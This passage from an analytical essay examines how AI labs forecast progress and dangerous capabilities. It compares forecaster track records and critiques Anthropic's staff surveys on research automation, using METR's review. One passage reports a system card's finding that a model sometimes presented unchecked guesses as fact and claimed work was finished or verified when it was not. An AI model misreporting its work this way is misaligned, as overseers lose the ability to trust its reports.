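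Questions about adoption outside the lab are more like those on which analysts beat managers. How quickly hospitals or banks adopt a model depends on their budgets, the law and the economy, and a lab sees only its own customers. The same problem affects forecasts of dangerous uses, such as how many criminal groups will try to use a model for hacking.

| Question | People most likely to have useful evidence |
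|---|---|
| How will a partly trained model score next month? | Evaluation and training staff |
| When will the next training run start? | Leaders and the staff who manage computing power |
| When will a rival reach the same ability? | Nobody reliably, so both insiders and outsiders |
| How quickly will other organisations adopt it? | Sales staff, customers and outside economists |

Of these, only the start of a training run depends mainly on the leaders' own decisions.

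### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Even people with full access to a lab's data may describe its progress differently. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

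*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) covers an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements can be true. Suppose human work alone used to raise the index by 12 points a year. Progress then gets harder, so the same people would now add only 8 points, and AI adds the other 4. The index still rises by 12 points a year, so progress has not sped up, but AI accounts for a third of the gain. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent work in mind than the October report covered. The headline refers to faster releases, and a company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster.

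Kavukcuoglu's account and the October report would conflict if both were meant to explain the same improvement, such as Argon's score. Even then, neither his rank nor the report's figures would give an outsider a good reason to prefer one over the other, since an index that measures total progress can't by itself show what caused it. Google could check whether its researchers disagree by asking them separately how many points the index would have gained over the past year if nobody had used AI. If most said 8, they would agree with both statements. If half said 4 and half said 12, the company would have a disagreement to resolve before it forecast the next model.

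## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately

A lab whose researchers disagree about the next model can check who was right about earlier ones. No lab has published enough of its internal forecasts for outsiders to compare the accuracy of its leaders and staff, so the evidence comes from public forecasts. Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. By one count, company leaders' public statements were more accurate than the forecasts of experts or superforecasters. But a structured survey of people who follow AI closely produced nearly correct forecasts of several test scores a year ahead.

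### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that whatever leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

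Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In 2025 Todd forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected the best model to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most forecasters expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

METR's time horizon measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. Most forecasters expected the best model to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but a model reached that level in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked on track in October.

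Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey asking when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven unsolved problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

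Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. Todd had also thought of progress as adding a similar number of percentage points each year, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. They underestimated its capabilities more than its economic effects.

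These errors are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single surprise, faster general progress, could have caused most of them. If r is the typical correlation between the errors on any two questions, n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth fewer than two. Someone who simply expected fast progress would have done well on nearly all of them.

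### Experts and superforecasters

A tournament that began in 2022 shows the same pattern over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

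| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but perhaps only because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They were less accurate about climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, experts forecast 60 times the amount actually captured and superforecasters 32 times. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were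 about equally accurate.

The tournament supports combining forecasts, because the median was much more accurate than the typical individual. But even the median did not clearly beat a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. A lab that surveys its staff should therefore also record what the trend alone would predict, so that it can later check whether the staff's forecasts were more accurate.

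The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Each month, 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations answer five or six questions, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For a quantity such as a test score, each person gives a central estimate and a range that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below and a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning and can win prizes for accuracy.

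These procedures did not prevent forecasts that were much too low. In mid-2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Models passed both figures more than four years early. The median expert also gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, though a tenth of the experts gave it at least 44.5%.

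Programming forecasts failed even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. On such a small test, each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so two or three problems can make a forecast miss by a wide margin.

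By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer predicted slower progress than experts on these questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert gave 2030. For the end of 2026, the two groups forecast time horizons of 3.5 and 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

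Both groups seem to have extrapolated from a slow trend. In 2025 one LEAP expert interpreted METR's results as roughly fourfold to tenfold growth per year. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, that growth implies 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of December. The two medians were below that range, and Todd's six hours was well inside it.

Participants in an earlier prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing power and research output, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

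### A survey that came close

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, got much better forecasts when it surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. They predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
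| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

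The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were slightly too high, partly because forecasters knew that labs were working hard to raise that score. Revenue forecasts were too low, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

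The survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, one of the abilities that labs most need to forecast. Some respondents thought the benchmark was too hard for models. Others expected labs to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the worst miss was again about a severe danger. Many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts much useful help with such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped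 the category.

### Why one survey did better

The two groups of forecasters differed in how closely they followed AI. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 73% said they had worked on AI or studied it. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. LEAP's median expert, asked in 2026 about a somewhat easier milestone, did not expect artificial general intelligence until around 2050.

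In the survey, people who expected powerful AI after 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it earlier, and perhaps slightly better, so expecting it soon does not explain the survey's accuracy. Familiarity with the benchmarks may have mattered more than views about the distant future. A lab could therefore choose panel members who follow test results closely, whether or not they expect rapid change.

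Forecasting only one year ahead also helped. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to look two or three years ahead, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the developments that followed. But LEAP's programming forecast also covered a short period, and it was out of date within weeks.

The trend that people extended probably explains more. Shortly before the survey, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so respondents had just seen how suddenly a score could jump. Some LEAP members with low forecasts argued instead that the fastest progress was already over.

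FrontierMath shows how much the choice of trend matters. Suppose someone at the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, had used that year's progress to forecast the score nine months later. They could have measured the year's progress from either the 2% before o3 or the 24% after it. They could then have assumed either that the score would keep rising by the same number of points a year or that its odds would keep multiplying by the same factor.

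| Start of the trend | Same gain in points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Working with odds is sensible because a score cannot exceed 100%. But the 91% forecast also depended on choosing the earlier starting point, which only hindsight shows was the better choice. Four reasonable people could have made forecasts up to 38 points apart from the same data. Before combining forecasts that differ this much, a lab's facilitator should ask each panel member which trend they extended.

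### What company leaders predicted

Leaders have made bold public predictions, many of which have not yet resolved. Murphy and colleagues collected several of the predictions in the table. The verdicts on agents, code and Musk's prediction come from the *AI Forecast Ledger*, an anonymous website that grades well-known AI forecasts.

| Who | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
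| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025: AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025: AI would write 90% of code within six months | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025: AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
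| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025: a Millennium Prize Problem was "close" to a solution, within a year to a year and a half | About two months late: OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Hassabis's prediction was the most useful of these to forecasters. DeepMind was working with mathematicians on the problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Murphy and colleagues report that many LEAP members with high forecasts cited Hassabis's prediction, while those with low forecasts usually ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt was also one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics. According to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

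AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one hit among the five forecasts it had settled by September, which seems to contradict Todd's favourable verdict on leaders. One difference is that the website counts a forecast as missed if the event comes after the deadline, while Todd's rule of thumb allows for some delay, so he would still consider a six-month forecast good if the event took nine months. The website also selects the "loudest" predictions, which may be bolder than most, and one of its four misses, about radiologists, did not come from the head of an AI company.

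A lab would need to know which kind of error matters for its decision. Suppose a leader expects a dangerous ability within six months, and a security system takes nine months to build. A loose reading of Todd's rule suggests that the ability is equally likely to arrive at any time between six and 18 months from now, which would leave a 25% chance that it arrives before the security system is ready. An error of a few months can therefore change the lab's decision even when it is too small to harm the leader's reputation.

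Vague wording also makes leaders' forecasts hard to score. Reasonable people could disagree about whether agents "joined the workforce" in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, note that general-purpose agents struggled to find users that year, while Anthropic's programming agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. Amodei's prediction also didn't specify whose code AI would write. Most of these statements include no probability, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores.

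Leaders choose when to make a prediction, whereas LEAP members have to answer whatever the institute asks. A leader can talk about mathematics when the company's results there are promising and avoid subjects where they are not. Leaders also have commercial reasons to sound confident, since investors, customers and potential employees are listening. A public statement may therefore differ from the forecast the same person uses to plan a training run.

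Panels and leaders have seldom answered the same questions. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly compare the leaders' claims with LEAP's forecasts. In their closest comparison, they reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of LEAP members would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress. Someone could be sure that progress would be rapid and still answer 23% if they expected most of their colleagues to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a critic explained the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

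### What the leaders' record is worth

Leaders may have come closer because they had private information about unreleased models, or just because they expected fast progress at a time when progress was fast. The climate forecasts show that optimism can look like skill in one field and poor judgement in another. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, leaders might have had the worst record of any group.

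People who expected fast progress but did not run AI companies also forecast well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI improving rapidly towards superintelligence, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in February 2026 that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd puts the pace at 70–90%.

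The scenario was too slow in places. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion by then. It was too fast on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Its writers published every prediction and result, but they graded most of these predictions themselves, so the grades call for some caution.

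Murphy and colleagues found little evidence that industry staff expected faster AI progress than other experts did. They compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The industry group included technical staff at leading AI companies. All the groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences.

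Leaders' record therefore gives a panel good reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously, but it does little to justify leaving the forecasting to leaders. A lab could put the same questions to its leaders and its staff and compare their probabilities for the same events, which the public record doesn't allow.

### AI systems as forecasters

A lab could also ask AI systems for forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events, and that general models such as Claude and ChatGPT are about six months behind. A team of superforecasters may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to answer a question, so AI makes it far cheaper to ask many questions and repeat them often.

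Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that the people were better, but four of the professionals beat every individual AI system.

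Forecast accuracy depends as much on which AI systems are included as on which people are. When Metaculus combined all 274 AI systems instead of the best ten, the combined forecast's score fell to −12.08.

Results on another test, ForecastBench, also suggest that AI and superforecasters are now about equal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system in July 2026 came from Cassi AI. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern unusual events. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters object that this old baseline and the many data-heavy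 questions favour AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Some earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests. The Metaculus contests avoid this because everyone forecasts before the event. De Neufville argued in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but changed that view a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), as AI systems rose up the Metaculus rankings. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems.

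AI systems are much worse at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5%. OpenAI announced a solution within months, and if that counts as a yes, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90. Some specialists Alexander spoke to suspect this was just bad luck. But the forecast underestimated progress, as forecasts of AI usually do, so a lab shouldn't rely on AI forecasts to correct its staff's caution.

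Researchers have also built whole panels out of language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the Delphi method with models as both the experts and the facilitator. A three-round human Delphi study usually takes three to four months, while this version can be rerun whenever new evidence arrives.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on three hacking benchmarks with known results. They hid one AI agent's score and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the descriptions and scores of the others. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores. They were typically off by about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other scores. The estimates became much worse when the researchers also hid the names of the agents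 and benchmarks, so they relied on the models' knowledge of the agents as well as patterns in the numbers.

This test used only one round of answers, so it does not show whether passing comments between the simulated experts improves their estimates. The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human-expert studies with simulated panels, which agreed with the human experts on most quantities. The simulated and human experts disagreed on one question about ransomware because its wording was ambiguous. The researchers found the ambiguity by reading the simulated experts' reasons, then clarified the question and ran it again. A lab could likewise test its questions on a simulated panel before taking up its staff's time.

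The hidden scores belonged to agents that already existed, so high correlations do not mean the panels can predict the next generation. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Labs will often have to forecast in this situation, because they usually expect a new frontier model to be better than every earlier one.

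## Whether staff forecast candidly when a decision depends on the answer

Employees often hold shares in their lab and have a manager to please, so they may skew a forecast that could delay a release. AI systems consulted by the lab have neither incentive. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are the best-documented example of a lab asking employees a question whose answer could delay a release. They suggest that badly designed questions and honest mistakes can do as much damage as a lack of candour.

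### Sixteen employees and one question

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model with that ability would have crossed a capability threshold that required Anthropic to show it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the automated tests that could have ruled out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

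Staff had to say whether three months of work on the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act) could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five directly. Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded afterward that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

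Anthropic's February Risk Report relied on the same survey result, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The most serious flaw was the answer scale, whose lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

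The survey's wording may also have anchored people towards reassuring answers. The title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers were a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw nothing improper in telling staff what the survey was for, but recommended more neutral wording.

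METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with the people who gave alarming answers, since employees may find it harder to give such an answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think, from Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, that anyone had pressed the five hard. But one of them never directly said that the model fell short, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one person who did not answer directly.

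METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on different evidence. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but allowed it without redactions.

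### What "under 50%" leaves out

Suppose a lab takes a precaution when the combined forecast is above 15%, as in the earlier examples. If all its staff answer "under 50%", their mean forecast could be 2% or 45%, so the lab can't tell whether to take the precaution.

The first answers about Opus 4.6 were more informative than the final ones. Count "already possible" as 100% and "likely" as at least 50%. Even if the other eleven people thought there was no chance at all, the mean would have been at least

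(2 × 100% + 3 × 50% + 11 × 0%) / 16 = 22%.

A lab that used the mean and a 15% action threshold would have taken the precaution. After the follow-ups, the mean of the 15 direct answers could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. The median could have been anywhere below 50% both before and after the follow-ups.

Anthropic may have been right to discard the five answers, because an answer from someone who misread the question gives a lab no information about it. But some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Nobody followed up with those eleven, so Anthropic could discover only the mistakes that made answers more alarming.

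The 15% threshold is invented. Anthropic had set no number, but it expected a model that had crossed its own threshold to get many positive answers across most fields of work. Anthropic also thought it was unclear how far the model was below that threshold, so it published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required. The survey's flaws therefore affected this precaution less than they might have.

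METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting staff enter any percentage. Entering a percentage takes no longer than ticking a box and lets the lab calculate a mean, compare that mean with the action threshold and score the answers later.

### The survey's short history

The Opus 4.6 survey followed similar surveys about earlier models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that none of seven researchers thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do all the work of a junior colleague. Two months later, none of 18 thought Claude Opus 4.5 could, and most of them were among the heaviest users of Anthropic's programming tool. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Heavy users often have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model don't know what it can do.

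In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three more months of work on its scaffolding. Even if the other 13 gave it no chance, the mean estimate would be about 17%. This time Anthropic left the answers as they were, though it suspected that talking to the respondents, as it had before, would have lowered the numbers.

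Anthropic said the results of its staff survey were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that they did not rule out that it was one. After the survey, Anthropic settled the matter by something close to leadership deliberation, relying mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic considered this an informed decision but admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for it.

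The next system cards have no survey of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) relies on the company's daily experience with the model, the trend in its test scores and unpublished internal measures. Anthropic also searched 886 everyday uses of the model for mistakes. In 41 of them the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. Such records are better evidence of what a model does wrong today than opinions are, but they are less useful for predicting what three months of better scaffolding would fix, which was the question in the surveys.

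Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds a test called CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as still "far from substituting" for research staff.

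A survey question about CoBench would work better than the one about a "drop-in replacement" did. A lab could ask staff, "What is the chance that our best model scores at least 85% on CoBench by the end of March?" That question has a date and an answer that nobody can dispute afterwards, and staff can give any probability. A high score would still not prove that a model could do a researcher's job, because CoBench tests only whether a model can find the causes of problems.

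Anthropic announced its newest models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thought this usually led to good decisions, but disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The day after releasing the models, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold after all.

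### Honest people can be wrong about their own work

METR doubted Anthropic's survey partly because of an experiment METR had run. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI.

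Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers had no launch to protect and gained nothing from praising AI, so this was probably an honest mistake that anonymity would not have corrected.

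The slowdown finding itself is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). With AI, programmers from the first study now seemed to take 18% less time and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

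Staff estimates at Anthropic rose much faster than these measurements. With Opus 4.6, the 16 survey respondents estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research staff a month later. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and METR also suspected that staff had overestimated it.

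Even a true fourfold gain would not mean that the company was making progress four times as fast. If staff do a share f of the work that determines the pace, and AI makes them s times faster at it, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose a company spends half its time on staff work and half waiting for experiments to run. If staff become four times as fast, the company moves 1.6 times as fast, and if they are really only twice as fast, it moves 1.33 times as fast. However fast the staff become, the company can't double its pace unless it also shortens the waiting. Asking staff about their own output is therefore a poor way to find out whether a company has crossed a threshold defined by its rate of progress. Anthropic did not use the fourfold figure this way, and estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled in speed.

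In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures depend less on how productive employees feel, but they do depend on which tasks employees give the agent. Suppose an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If staff give it equal numbers of each, it completes 40%. If they learn to give it four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 52%, although the agent is no better. The bias can also lower the rate, since people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. METR's random assignment avoids this problem for the tasks that programmers submit,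 but OpenAI's method can cover far more work. A lab could combine the two by randomly choosing a few tasks each week and giving them to an agent whether or not anyone expects it to succeed.

### Shares, careers and targets

Employees with shares can lose money when a lab delays a release. Suppose one person in the earlier panel of eight, the one who privately believes there is a 60% chance that a model will cross a dangerous threshold, is an engineer with $2 million in shares. The engineer expects a delay to reduce the shares' value by 5%, or $100,000. Writing 20% instead of 60% would leave the panel's median unchanged but pull its mean below the 15% that triggers the precaution, so the lab would skip it.

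In practice the engineer doesn't know the other answers. If they think there is a 1% chance that their answer will determine the decision, misreporting it is worth an expected $1,000 to them. Writing 20% while believing 60% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.16, so an accuracy prize would have to pay at least $6,250 per point of Brier score to offset that gain. Few labs would pay that much on every question. Using the median forecast would cost less, as would including some panel members who own no shares.

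Money can also push forecasts upwards, because a catastrophe could make employees' shares worthless, which gives them a financial reason to want precautions. Someone who cares more about safety than money might write 60% while believing 10%, to make sure the lab acts. Career interests can bias forecasts in either direction, since a researcher may want to protect a launch date, while an evaluator's team may grow if a model turns out to be dangerous.

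There is little direct evidence of how much any of this distorts forecasts at AI labs. In Google's prediction markets, employees were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. At Anthropic, five of the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 gave alarming answers, even though the survey's wording encouraged reassuring ones and the company knew who had given each answer. That suggests many staff are willing to be candid, at least before anyone asks them to explain their answers.

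For an earlier survey on how its engineers and researchers used AI, Anthropic recruited 132 of them through internal channels and direct messages. It acknowledged that they might have given flattering answers, since the survey was not anonymous and was about their own employer's product. A wish to please their employer would make staff overstate how much AI helps them and understate how dangerous it is, so a lab can't assume that its employees' forecasts will be generally too high or generally too low.

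A forecast can also become a target. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first goal.

A public goal motivates people to meet it, as intended, but it also gives them a reason to interpret it generously when the date arrives. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted alone. Whether that counts as intern-level performance depends on what one expects of interns.

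Anthropic's staff faced nearly the opposite incentive on a similar question. OpenAI met a goal if its staff judged that they had an AI intern, whereas Anthropic would have had to justify its safeguards if its staff judged that they had an AI entry-level researcher. Equally honest staff at the two companies could therefore judge equally capable models differently by interpreting vague terms in the most convenient way.

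To reduce this problem, a lab can write the test for success before it announces a goal and let someone outside the team judge the result. It should also ask for a probability separately from the goal, because a goal of "by March 2028" might mean OpenAI considers success 80% or 20% likely.

### Forecasts about options the lab rejects

A lab can't score its forecasts for runs it cancels, so its record covers mainly runs with low forecasts of danger. The lab can therefore discover only that its panel underestimated the danger. Suppose a panel gives each of ten proposed runs a 30% chance of producing a dangerous ability, and the lab cancels all ten. If the true chance was 5%, nobody will find out that the panel's forecasts were far too high.

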